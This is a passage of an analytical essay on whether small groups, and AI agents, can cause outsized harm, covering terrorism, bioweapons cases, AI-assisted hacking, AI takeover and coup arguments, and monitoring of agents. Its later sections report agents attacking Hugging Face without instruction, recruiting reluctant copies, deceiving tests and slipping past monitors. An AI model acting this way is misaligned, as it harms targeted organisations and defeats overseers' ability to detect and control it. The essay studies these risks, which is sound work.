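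The effect of deterrence is also hard to measure, because nobody can count the people who considered an attack and gave up. The low number of plots might be a result of the spending. Mueller and Stewart reply that there were few plots even in the first months after the attacks, before most of the new measures were in place, and that a determined attacker could always find an unguarded target. Their reply is fairly persuasive for shopping centres and less so for aircraft, where the choice of target matters to the attacker. Whether threats of punishment deter terrorists is a separate dispute. Trager's *Deterring Terrorism* reports that many scholars and the Bush administration held that traditional deterrence wouldn't work against them.

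The largest omission is war, which Mueller and Stewart leave out of their main calculation. They note, however, that the extra security spending would also break even if it stopped one attack in roughly thirty years that would otherwise set off a war like the one in Iraq. City Journal similarly argues from its own tally that preventing such attacks has immense value because a single successful attack can cost trillions. Mueller and Stewart conclude instead that the country should learn not to overreact, which would cost almost nothing. City Journal and Mueller and Stewart disagree more about politics than about the sums, since heavy spending on prevention makes more sense if a country expects to start a war after the next attack than if it can rely on its leaders to stay calm.

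### How far restraint is possible

Mueller and Stewart argue that leaders have more freedom to hold back than they often think. Ronald Reagan withdrew from Lebanon after the 1983 bombing and easily won re-election in 1984. After the bombing of a Pan Am airliner over Lockerbie in 1988, the United States mostly relied on patient police work. India didn't attack Pakistan after gunmen based there killed more than 160 people in Mumbai in 2008, despite public demands to do so. None of these decisions seems to have done the leaders much harm.

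City Journal argues that such restraint is unrealistic after an attack as large as September 11, and that holding back would have invited more attacks by signalling weakness. The comparisons are imperfect, since none of those attacks killed thousands of people in an American city. The point about weakness also has some support, because bin Laden cited Beirut as proof that Americans would run. But withdrawing after an attack is different from responding narrowly. Hunting down the people responsible while sparing bystanders punishes the attackers without giving them the backlash they may want, and Kydd and Walter recommend much the same against both attrition and provocation. A narrow response requires good intelligence, which governments often lack just after a surprise attack.

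An institution that aims for restraint can also do too little. Jaguar Land Rover's decision to shut down its own computers was expensive, but leaving them on might have been worse. An institution overreacts only when its response does more harm than it prevents, and the people in charge have to judge this before they know what the attackers can do. Some cases look easier to judge in hindsight, such as the thousands of arrests that followed the ban on Palestine Action.

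If most of the harm is induced, a small group's leverage depends partly on politics outside its control. In October 2000 al-Qaeda bombed an American destroyer, the USS Cole, in Yemen and killed 17 sailors, and the United States did almost nothing in return. Less than a year later, al-Qaeda's September 11 attacks drew the country into two long wars. Those attacks were far larger and struck at home, so some difference in the response was inevitable. But the plotters didn't choose the president and couldn't make him invade Iraq. The bombings in Madrid and London a few years later probably cost $2 billion to $3 billion each, and neither led to a new war. Anyone who hopes to match the $16 million in harm per dollar spent on September 11 is relying on a government to make similar choices again.

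## Whether better tools let fewer people do more harm

A group that can't rely on its target to overreact has to do more of the harm itself, and better tools might make that possible. The astronomer Martin Rees has warned for over twenty years that technology is reducing the number of people needed to cause a disaster. In a *Sunday Times* interview posted by CSER, a Cambridge research centre he co-founded, he predicts that new technologies will let small groups or even individuals have a global effect.

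In 2003 Martin Rees gave a 50 percent chance that a single act of bioterrorism or a laboratory accident would kill a million people by 2020. The psychologist Steven Pinker later bet him $200 that it wouldn't happen, according to the New Statesman. No terrorist killed anywhere near that many people. But Rees was still discussing who had won months after the deadline, in *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (2021), because Covid-19 had killed millions and people disagree about where it came from. If the virus escaped from a laboratory, Rees arguably won, but that would be evidence about accidents, not about what a few determined people can do.

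### How many people have the means

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines that physicists had discovered a way to make a nuclear bomb from household materials. Any bright student could soon have worked out how, and he thinks extortionists, nihilists and the merely curious would have destroyed many cities. Real nuclear bombs require material that is very hard to produce, which he considers lucky.

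Bostrom uses the term "Type-1 vulnerability" for a technology so destructive and easy to use that it makes the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, given how little governments can now do to police individuals or coordinate with one another. By devastation he means the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He assumes that a few people, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would cause this even if doing so greatly harmed them. He considers it an open question whether such a technology is waiting to be discovered, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that none is.

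The argument works even if almost nobody wants to do such a thing. Suppose one person in ten million would try if they could. If $N$ people have the means, the chance of at least one attempt is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-7})^N$$

| People with the means | Chance of at least one attempt | Chance of at least one success, if 1 attempt in 100 works |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 1 million | 9.5% | 0.1% |
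| 100 million | Almost certain | 9.5% |

A tool can therefore raise the danger by giving more people the means to do harm or by making each attempt more likely to work. The table is based on the assumption that willingness is unrelated to ability, which is doubtful because years of training may deter people who want to kill at random, and employers can vet specialists.

### What instructions leave out

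Sceptics accept that information and equipment have become cheaper, but think a lack of tacit knowledge still limits what small groups can do. Tacit knowledge is practical skill that people learn by doing and can't easily pass on in writing. For example, someone can read an excellent book about the violin and still be unable to play it.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biological weapons at George Mason University, thinks assessments of new technology badly underrate the need for hands-on expertise. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, she describes how a Soviet institute designed an anthrax weapon and sent detailed instructions and samples to a factory at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan. The factory's staff couldn't produce the weapon until a team of its designers came to work beside them, and they then needed three more years to adapt the process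 to local conditions. The whole effort took five years, even though the staff were professionals with a superpower's funding and didn't have to hide from the police.

She adds that no one person holds all the necessary knowledge. Some of it belongs to teams and disappears when they break up, and some depends on how an organisation runs its work. Secret programmes do especially badly here because measures that prevent detection also stop people from learning from one another, as dividing a terrorist group into cells does. Her earlier book, *Barriers to Bioweapons*, draws on interviews with former American and Soviet weapons scientists and finds that such programmes rarely achieve what their sponsors expect, however much they spend.

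Ouagrham-Gormley also objects to studies that look only at the first stage of making a weapon. Suppose a group has an even chance of completing each of a project's five stages. It finishes the project about 3 percent of the time. A new tool that raises the chance to 90 percent at two of the stages would increase that to about 10 percent, and one that does so at all five would increase it to 59 percent. Someone who tested the tool only at the stages where it helps would greatly overestimate the danger.

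Tacit knowledge may not stay necessary, however. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* (Marris, Jefferson and Lentzos, 2014) quotes a paper that describes synthetic biology as "a sustained, well-funded assault" on the need for it, since the field's declared aim is to make biology easier to engineer. Marris and her co-authors are sceptical of this, and complain that influential policy reports on the subject never mention tacit knowledge. Ouagrham-Gormley points out that people have predicted the same loss of barriers with each new technology since the 1980s. Those failed predictions are a fair reason for doubt, but the barriers could still fall.

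### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo had far more money and talent than most groups that have tried to kill large numbers of people. By 1995 the cult had about 10,000 members in Japan and many more abroad. One of its leaders estimated its net worth at about $1.5 billion, according to Kyle Olson's *Aum Shinrikyo* (1999). Its members were also highly committed. About a dozen people close to the leader, Shoko Asahara, personally carried out murders and attacks, which made it hard for them to leave.

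The fullest account of Aum Shinrikyo's weapons programmes is *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), which draws on interviews with former members, some of them on death row. *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, a summary by Bleek, a political scientist who worked on the early part of that research, says the cult spent millions of dollars and built large facilities. The cult tried to spread botulinum toxin and anthrax in and around Tokyo. *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack*, a paper on an earlier case, counts ten failed attempts by Aum. Nobody is known to have fallen ill from these attacks. One member fell into a tank of what was meant to be botulinum toxin and nearly drowned, but showed no sign of poisoning.

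Aum seems to have failed because it probably never had a dangerous strain of either organism, its production was contaminated, and its equipment for spreading what it produced worked poorly. The head of the biological programme had trained as a virologist and had little experience with bacteria. When Danzig presented the study, he said, "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab" (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011).

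Organisation was a problem too. Senior members exaggerated their progress to please Asahara. The police were very slow to investigate the cult, but whenever they showed interest, its leaders panicked and shut the programmes down for a while. Devotion kept members trying through years of failure, but it didn't improve their skill in microbiology, and it may have discouraged them from telling Asahara that nothing worked.

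The chemical programme did better, partly because trained chemists can rely more on written instructions. In 1994 Aum released the nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto, killing seven people. On 20 March 1995 its members released sarin on five Tokyo underground trains. Kyle Olson reports 12 dead and just under 3,800 injured, while Zanders, in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*, reports 13 dead and more than 5,500 injured. By either count, the harm was large for the number of attackers. But the Madrid train bombers of 2004, who had far less money than Aum, killed about 190 people with ordinary explosives.

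The Tokyo attack could have been much worse. Aum had built a plant to produce sarin by the tonne, but an accident had put it out of use, and the cult attacked in a hurry because it knew police raids were coming. *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, a study of the cult's failures with biological weapons, concludes that biological attacks may be far harder than people often claim. Bleek agrees, but thinks much of the trouble came from Aum's bungling, which a later group might avoid.

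One case can't settle this. Even ten independent failures in a row would be compatible with a success rate of up to about 26 percent per attempt, at the 95 percent confidence level. Aum's failures weren't independent. If the group never had a dangerous strain, all ten attempts failed for the same reason and are weak evidence about how a group that did have one would do.

### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, someone posted at least five envelopes containing anthrax to American journalists and senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The US Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) also lists 35 contaminated postal facilities and mailrooms. The postal service closed one large sorting centre for 26 months and another for almost 41. About 10,000 people took antibiotics as a precaution. Investigators worked more than 600,000 hours on the case,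 or roughly 300 years of full-time work.

The Justice Department concluded that Bruce Ivins carried out the anthrax letter attacks alone. Ivins was a scientist at the US Army's main laboratory for defence against biological weapons. Investigators traced the anthrax in the letters to a batch he had made and looked after there. He killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the case.

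There are real doubts about the finding. The National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011) reports that an expert committee thought the scientific evidence alone could not show where the anthrax came from. GAO's *Anthrax* (2014), a review by the investigative arm of Congress, found that the FBI hadn't worked out how uncertain its genetic results were, though it took no position on Ivins's guilt. According to PBS's *New Report Casts Doubt on FBI Anthrax Investigation*, the FBI replied that it had never relied on the science alone. It also had evidence such as Ivins's unusual late hours in the laboratory before the letters were posted. But the bureau had earlier spent years investigating another scientist, Steven Hatfill, whom it later cleared.

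If the FBI was right about Ivins, one trained insider did more harm with anthrax than a cult with thousands of members and a fortune, which supports Ouagrham-Gormley's emphasis on skill. Ivins wouldn't have needed a cheap new tool, because his employer had given him the training, the laboratory and the anthrax. But this also means that an institution that prepares for an attack may create some of the few people able to carry one out. Even if the FBI had the wrong man, the sender was probably someone with specialist skills or access.

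### A trial with 153 novices

AI could weaken the barrier if it can teach beginners what they would otherwise learn from a colleague. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a laboratory. In the study, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt five tasks chosen to resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet. The rest could also use the best models then available from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions switched off.

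Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

The other results slightly favour AI. In the cell-growing task, 69 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the others, and they finished about six days sooner on average. The researchers also broke the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Pooling all the data, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 2.6.

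So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit from AI. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only a 36 percent chance of detecting it. Experts and experienced forecasters had expected 27 percent of the AI group and 12 percent of the others to finish, so they overestimated both how well beginners would do without AI and how much AI would help.

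Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which makes sense if the missing skill is easier to show than to describe. Specialists had thought beginners would struggle to learn to grow cells without a teacher, but more than half of the people without AI managed it, so some tacit knowledge may be easier to pick up than sceptics suppose.

Being able to plan something may also be quite different from being able to do it. In a small trial Anthropic published in May 2025, people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Plans by those using its model Claude Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as plans by those with only the internet. Participants in the laboratory trial could use the same model, but it made no clear difference to how many finished.

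The result is now a weak guide to what AI can do. The trial ended in August 2025, and the leading models of December 2026 are far more capable. Much of the difficulty came from models giving wrong answers on one of the core tasks, and newer models probably make fewer such mistakes. Better models should help less with unsteady hands or a contaminated dish, though they may be better at spotting the problem in a photograph if users upload one, and 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture. People have also had more practice using AI. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the trial as an estimate of the worst case.

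The trial was also easier in some ways than a real attempt, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, and nobody had to combine the tasks into one project or hide from the police. Even at the top of the plausible range, about 85 percent of novices with AI would fail to finish the core tasks. That matters a good deal for a group of four, but less for Bostrom's argument, in which millions of people might have the means and only one has to succeed.

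### Hacking with AI

Hacking has fewer of these obstacles. An AI model can't do physical lab work for someone, but it can write and run a program, detect within seconds that it failed, and try again. Mistakes also barely set the attacker back, unless they alert the target.

In August 2025 Anthropic reported that one criminal had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals, emergency services and government bodies. The criminal then threatened to publish the data and sometimes demanded more than $500,000. The AI did much of the work of breaking in, selected which data to take and helped to set the ransoms. Anthropic thought this would otherwise have required a team. Victims may have paid much less than the criminal demanded, or nothing.

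Three months later Anthropic described a larger campaign, which it attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. China denied involvement. The hackers targeted about thirty organisations and broke into a few. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, while people chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six important points in each intrusion.

If AI does 80 to 90 percent of a job, each person can in principle do five to ten times as much. But the model often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made things up, such as passwords that didn't work, so people had to check its results. If checking takes a tenth as long as the original job, each person can do three to five times as much. Four people could still do the work of twelve to twenty, with far fewer members who could expose the group.

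A case from 2026 suggests AI helps less against good defences. In February, Amazon's security staff reported that a Russian-speaking criminal, or perhaps a small group, had used commercial AI services to break into more than 600 network security devices in over 55 countries within about five weeks. The attackers had limited skills and mostly failed when they tried anything difficult. When they met a well-protected network, they moved on to an easier one. They were making the same entry-point calculation as other attackers, but with AI each attempt took less effort.

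The companies that publish these reports can describe only the misuse they catch, and they have an interest in showing both that their models are powerful and that they police their use well. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic's November report gave too little technical evidence for others to check. OpenAI's October 2025 threat report was less dramatic, and said that most of the attackers the company had banned were using AI to do familiar things faster. Attackers can also do great damage without much help from AI, as the 2025 intrusions at British retailers appear to show.

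### Terrorists and ordinary weapons

Most terrorists who use AI will probably use it for ordinary attacks, because guns, vehicles and simple bombs are easier to use than biological weapons and usually more deadly. *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack* cites an estimate that biological attacks make up 0.02 percent of all terrorist attacks. In the attack it describes, followers of an Indian guru made 751 people ill in Oregon but killed nobody.

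Investigators say a few attackers have already used AI chatbots to prepare. In January 2025 a serving American soldier blew up a rented truck outside a hotel in Las Vegas, and police said he had used ChatGPT in his planning. In May 2025 a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, after using an AI chatbot to research explosives, according to federal investigators. Only the attacker died in each case. OpenAI said that in the Las Vegas case ChatGPT had only repeated information already on the internet, so the attacker might have managed just as well without it.

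AI could help plotters more by replacing accomplices than by improving weapons. In START's count, people who plotted entirely alone succeeded unusually often, probably because nobody could inform on them. A plotter who gets advice or encouragement from a chatbot doesn't have to seek it from a stranger who may work for the FBI.

Asking a chatbot adds a risk, however, because the company may keep a record and can report the user to the police. If asking is an eleventh step in the ten-step plan, with the same 10 percent chance of discovery, the plan's chance of success falls from 35 to 31 percent. A model that runs on the plotter's own computer removes this risk. The best models of that kind are some months behind the leading ones, but advice about ordinary attacks doesn't require the best model.

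### What defenders gain

Institutions can use the same tools, and they can test all their own systems openly and repair what they find, while an intruder has to search without being noticed. In a 2025 competition run by the Pentagon's research agency, AI systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws. In early 2026, one of Anthropic's models found 22 security flaws in the Firefox web browser within two weeks, and Firefox's maker, Mozilla, fixed most of them in its next release.

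Small improvements at every entry point can greatly reduce the chance of a break-in, from 63 to 10 percent in the earlier example. But if AI also lets attackers try ten times as often, and the attempts are independent, the chance goes back up to about 63 percent.

AI tools also help people defend against fraud. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as criminals used it to run them. The estimate doesn't show whether people saved more money than they lost, because one successful fraud can cost more than many warnings save.

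Better tools are likely to help some defenders more than others. Mozilla can send a repair to millions of browsers almost at once, but a hospital may run old equipment that hasn't been updated for years. Attackers can also study a published repair to learn what to look for in systems that still lack it. Large companies can pay staff to keep up with repairs, but many of their suppliers can't, and an attacker who fails against a large company may get in through one of its suppliers.

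## The arguments over whether AI agents could do the same

People who have used AI in attacks have mostly picked the targets themselves and treated the AI as a tool. But AI agents might also make up most of an attacking group, either because one person starts them or because they pursue a goal nobody gave them. Whether such a group could do outsized harm depends partly on how many attackers it contains, which is hard to determine.

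### One attacker or a thousand

Accounts of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face disagree widely about the number of attackers. Every's *Agents Find a Way* (2026) describes one OpenAI agent, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) describes two models. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), by the Princeton computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan, describes hundreds of agents. The last two counts are compatible, because one model can run as hundreds of copies, each with its own task.

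Suppose a man pays to run 1,000 copies of one model for 25 hours, at $2 an hour each, and they do $10 million of damage to a company on his orders. The man is their principal, meaning the person on whose behalf they act. Now suppose the same copies do the same damage during a test, without anyone telling them to.

| What to count | The man ordered the attack | Nobody ordered the attack |
|---|---|---|
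| Running copies | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Distinct goals | 1 | Between 1 and 1,000 |
| Human principals behind the attack | 1 | None |
| Computing power | $50,000 | $50,000, paid by whoever ran the test |

The loss is $10,000 per copy but $10 million per principal, the person who ordered the attack. If nobody ordered it, the loss per principal is undefined. Prosecutors still have reason to count principals, since only people can go to prison. Copies are easy to count, but their number is rather arbitrary, because the same $50,000 might pay for 100 copies of a larger model that do the same work.

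Whether a group of agents holds together depends partly on their goals, which are hard to count. A thousand copies that each pursue their own task may cooperate only while it helps them finish. Conversely, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that a group of agents could develop a goal that none of its members has. For example, pricing programs that each try to maximise one shop's profit may together keep prices high, although nobody told them to form a cartel.

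Computing power is probably the best measure for judging whether harm is outsized, because it has a price and doesn't depend on how the work is divided. The man in the example bought 25,000 hours of work, or about twelve years of one person's working time if each copy works at human speed. Each dollar he spent caused $200 of damage, whether he counts as one attacker or a thousand.

### Cheap copies

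Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made an early case for worry in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), on his blog Cold Takes. He assumed that AI systems no more capable than people were trying to overthrow humanity and asked whether they could succeed, leaving aside why they would try.

His answer relies on the fact that training a model takes far more computing power than running it. He supposed that training the first human-level system would take $10^{30}$ calculations and that running one copy would take $10^{14}$ a second:

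$$\frac{10^{30}}{10^{14}} = 10^{16} \text{ seconds} \approx 317 \text{ million years}$$

The computing power that produced the system could therefore run about 317 million copies for a year each. Karnofsky puts this at 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. Because the copies wouldn't sleep, matching their hours would take about 1.4 billion people working 2,000 hours a year. The inputs are very uncertain. If training took a tenth as much computing power and running a copy took ten times as much, the number of copies would fall to about 3 million, which is still more than the number of people in the United States armed forces and reserves.

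One objection is that people could switch off the AIs' servers. Karnofsky replies that the AIs could recruit human allies to rent other servers, or could appear to work normally for a company while using its machines for themselves. He expects some warning signs, but points out that revolutions also have warning signs and can still spread quickly once people see a chance of winning.

The need for allies weakens the argument more than he allows. If each ally has a 5 percent chance per year of exposing the plan, the rate used earlier for human groups, ten allies have a 60 percent chance of keeping it secret for a year. Allies who don't know whom they are working for can't knowingly betray the plan, though they may still notice something odd.

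Three hundred million copies are also not a small group, so Karnofsky's other scenario fits better. If people ran only a few human-level AIs, one of them might break into enough servers to copy itself, earn money, and rent more servers through human allies. A single agent would then matter mainly because it could become a large population, much as some activists matter because they win over many other people. It would need unused computing power and poor security, and it would have to go unnoticed until it had grown.

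Copies of an AI model would also make unusually good members of a committed group for several other reasons. Al-Qaeda had to find and train each of its hijackers, whereas anyone who can run one copy of a model can run a thousand if they can pay for the computing power. If one copy will take part in an attack when given certain instructions, most others given the same instructions probably will too. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio adds in *How Rogue AIs may Arise* that copies can pool what each of them learns, which people can do only slowly. Copies also don't need pay and have no prison sentence to fear, so if no person ordered the attack, nobody has to plan an escape.

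Agents that want the same thing may still fail to work together. Hammond and colleagues call this miscoordination and list it as one of three main ways groups of agents go wrong, along with conflict between agents with different goals and collusion between agents that ought to compete. Miscoordination would make a group of AI attackers less effective, much as it does cells of human attackers that can't talk to one another. The report deliberately concentrates on risks and covers the benefits of using many agents only briefly, so it isn't an estimate of how often these failures will happen.

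### Agents that already have access

Many AI agents already work inside institutions, so they don't have to break in as outsiders do. In *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, a 2025 commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, Paul Martin and Sarah Mercer define an insider as someone who betrays trust by misusing legitimate access. They think the definition applies equally well to an AI. An agent that handles a company's invoices could in principle commit fraud, leak data or sabotage the accounts without getting past any of the hundred doors in the entry-point calculation.

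Martin and Mercer expect AI insiders to be harder to detect than human ones, because they can take in more information and are better at finding patterns in it. The incidents of 2026 don't yet support this. Kapoor and Narayanan describe the agents involved as incompetent at hiding their traces. That could change as models improve, and we can only judge the agents that have been caught.

Most AI agents also can't handle physical objects, though they may be able to control machinery through software. A dishonest warehouse worker can carry off stock, while an agent would have to send an order to the wrong address and rely on a driver to deliver it. Martin and Mercer think employers could adapt the methods they use for staff, such as checking agents before granting them access and monitoring them continuously afterwards. An employer can also read everything an agent writes and limit which files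 it can open, which most employees would find intolerable.

### Seizing power with fewer people

AI might also help a few people take over an institution instead of attacking it. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that seizing power has always required the cooperation of many people, and that this need protects countries from would-be dictators. In August 1991, for example, Soviet hardliners failed to seize power partly because elite troops wouldn't storm the Russian parliament building. If AI systems did the work of soldiers and officials, a leader might no longer depend on people who could refuse orders.

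Suppose a coup needs five department heads to cooperate, and each does so with probability 0.7, independently of the others. The coup has a 17 percent chance of getting the cooperation it needs. If AI systems that always obey the leader replace three of the five, the chance rises to 49 percent.

Davidson and his co-authors describe a few ways this could happen. A head of state could insist on military AI systems that obey him personally. Someone at an AI company could build a secret loyalty into a system that a government later uses without detecting it. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan a coup or hack an army's computers. The researchers recommend rules against building AI that helps with coups, independent checks for hidden loyalties, and wider access to the most capable systems so that no small group has them to itself.

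This argument seems stronger than Karnofsky's in one way, because it relies on people wanting power, which is common, rather than on AI systems having goals of their own. It does require an institution to have already handed its important jobs to AI, or to have defences that a much stronger AI can defeat. The first condition may be slow to arise because governments adopt new technology slowly, but armies have strong reasons to hurry if they think a rival is ahead.

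*Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that a group might not need to control an army to stage a coup. It could use AI to disrupt important computer systems during a political crisis, and the better AI is at hacking, the fewer people this would take. This is a plausible way to do damage, but holding on to power afterwards is much harder, because somebody still has to run the country and get people to obey.

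### AI as normal technology

The best-known opposing case is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades while people stayed in charge. They explain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

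"AI as Normal Technology", by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, separates capability, what an AI system can do, from power, how far it can change the world. They accept that capability may keep growing indefinitely, but they think institutions can decide how much power to give an agent by letting it reach only the files it needs, making its actions reversible, and stopping it automatically when it crosses a set limit. A brilliant accounting agent that can't make payments over £500 without approval can't empty the company's bank account with a single payment, whatever its goals are.

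Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that anyone would put a badly behaved agent in an important position. If a robot sent to fetch paperclips "as quickly as possible" broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owner would switch it off and the maker would redesign it, long before anyone let it run a factory. Engineers sometimes train agents to pursue one objective over a long period, and such agents can learn to cheat. One agent in a boat-racing game learned to circle endlessly, hitting the same targets for points instead of finishing the race. They predicted that in the real world agents like this would be more ineffective than dangerous.

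They also predict that AI won't be much better than trained people at persuading someone to act against their own interests, which would make human allies hard to find too. They note that tests of AI persuasion often measure only whether people change an opinion or give up a small sum, which is weak evidence of whether an agent could talk someone into a serious crime. But an agent with money wouldn't need to be very persuasive, since people already take illegal jobs for cash.

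Narayanan and Kapoor's slow-adoption argument applies more to coups than to hacking. Criminal courts and insurers still mostly predict what people will do with simple, decades-old statistical methods, partly because newer ones are harder to check. If governments are as slow to replace soldiers and officials with AI, a leader will need human cooperation for a long time. But Narayanan and Kapoor leave out military AI, the kind that matters most for coups. They also accept in a 2026 follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, that attackers don't have to wait for institutions to adopt anything. The follow-up responds to *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), in which Thompson is more worried about AI's dangers.

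After the incidents of 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan said they had been too confident that AI companies would take basic precautions, had paid too little attention to the risks of models still being tested, and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking. They still think known methods of control would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. They see it as good news that agents misbehaved publicly while still far from able to do serious harm, because this gives people time to respond.

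This reading is reasonable, but the first admission matters a lot. Their 2025 argument shows that an institution can keep its agents weak, not that it will. They now say that controlling increasingly capable agents is an unsolved problem and will need much more investment. They would put extra money into control before alignment (making AI systems try to do what their developers and users intend). *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, disputes that control is enough without alignment. If an agent's abilities grow faster than the means of containing it, what it tries to do will matter more.

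### Records, short-lived goals and shared mistakes

Agents usually run on hardware that someone else owns, and the owner can record everything they do. Suppose 1,000 agents each take 100 forbidden actions, and a monitor catches one in 10,000 of them. It will still raise about ten correct alarms, and the chance that it raises none is less than one in 10,000. A human conspiracy that left as many traces would be at serious risk of discovery.

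However, staff would have to check the alarms, and most could be false. If the company's other agents take 100 million harmless actions over the same period and the monitor wrongly flags one in 10,000, it raises 10,000 false alarms along with the ten real ones, or a thousand for each real one. So records may be better for working out what happened than for stopping it in time, unless the monitor makes very few mistakes or the company can tolerate pausing its agents often.

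Agents may also lack anything like a lifelong cause. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, assumes that no agents with unlimited, insatiable goals will appear in the coming decades. He doesn't argue for this at length, but suggests that current training methods may naturally produce agents with limited goals, that unlimited ones might be too unpredictable to be useful, or that regulation might prevent them. An agent that stops when its task is over isn't committed the way someone who works unpaid for ten years is. But a lasting goal isn't always necessary, since the intrusion at Transport for London lasted only about four days. A person can also supply the commitment by giving new copies of an agent the same instructions every morning.

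Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Hammond and colleagues list this as a risk because one flaw could make agents fail in many places at once, but the similarity can also help a defender. Suppose a company plants a false password that sets off an alarm if an intruder uses it, and each of ten intruders has a 20 percent chance of doing so. If they act independently, the chance that none of them uses it is 11 percent. If they are identical copies that all react the same way, the chance is 80 percent, so the similarity favours the attackers at first. But once the company has found a trap that works on one copy, that trap will work on nearly all the others. Dividing identical agents into cells therefore protects them less than it would protect people, though an attacker could use several different models.

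Defenders can use the same models as attackers. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that automated tools have for years been better than unaided people at finding software flaws, and that these tools became core to defense even though criminals could get them freely. Kapoor and Narayanan still expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government offices to be at real risk.

Defenders also can't always get the best tools. According to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, Hugging Face had to use Chinese models against its attackers. It couldn't use the leading OpenAI and Anthropic models because the Trump administration had made the American companies limit their models' cybersecurity abilities before release. Restrictions meant to stop hackers can therefore also hold back defenders, particularly if the attacking agents run inside the company that made the model and aren't subject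 to the same limits.

### Which human limits still apply

Whether AI agents have a reason to free-ride, leaving the group's work to others, depends on how they are trained. A copy of a model has no wages to lose and no family to look after, so it has no reason to free-ride if training rewards each agent for the group's success. If training rewards each agent only for finishing its own task, it does have a reason, because helping the group takes effort away from that task. The Hugging Face case showed both willingness and reluctance to help. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) describes agents that accepted almost certain failure at their own tasks to help the rest. But the recruiting agents had to press reluctant ones, and they looked for agents with little of their budget left, much as strict churches tend to keep the members who would lose least by making a sacrifice.

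If 1,000 agents each have an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of reporting a plot, it stays secret only 37 percent of the time. If the agents are copies that all make the same choice, it stays secret 99.9 percent of the time. Human groups use loyalty and demands for sacrifice to get anywhere near that. But a company can test the same model in 10,000 simulated plots, which no police force can do with a suspect, and a model that joins one time in a thousand would join about ten of them. This method fails if the model can tell a test from a real situation and behaves well only in the test. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deceptive behaviour.

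Recruitment hardly limits someone who controls the hardware, because they can start another copy in seconds. It still limits an agent that wants help from copies working for other people, since the agent has to reach those copies and change what they do. The simulated populations of language models suggest that this could take anything from a few well-placed agents to most of the population. Recruitment is also still a limit wherever the plan needs human help.

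Every copy of a model has its full abilities from the start, so a group of agents doesn't need to train its members. But adding copies doesn't add missing skills the way adding people does, since all the copies may be unable to do the same job. Repeated attempts help only where luck plays a part and the agent can check the result, so they help more with hacking than with laboratory work.

**Supplies.** Agents don't need food or a safe house, but they need constant computing power, which costs money and belongs to someone. At $2 an hour each, running 1,000 copies for a year costs about $17.5 million, far more than most terrorist groups could afford. Agents avoid this cost if they run on stolen servers, or on a company's own servers without the company noticing. They may need little else to attack computers. A biological attack would still need materials, specialised equipment and tacit knowledge.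 Kapoor and Narayanan recommend better screening of synthetic DNA orders and closer tracking of dangerous materials, which would help whether the buyer was working for an AI agent or a cult.

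## What groups of AI agents have done so far

Debate about groups of AI agents was mostly theoretical until July 2026, when about 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had assigned each agent to work alone on a test of hacking skills. No person had told them to work together or to attack anyone outside the test.

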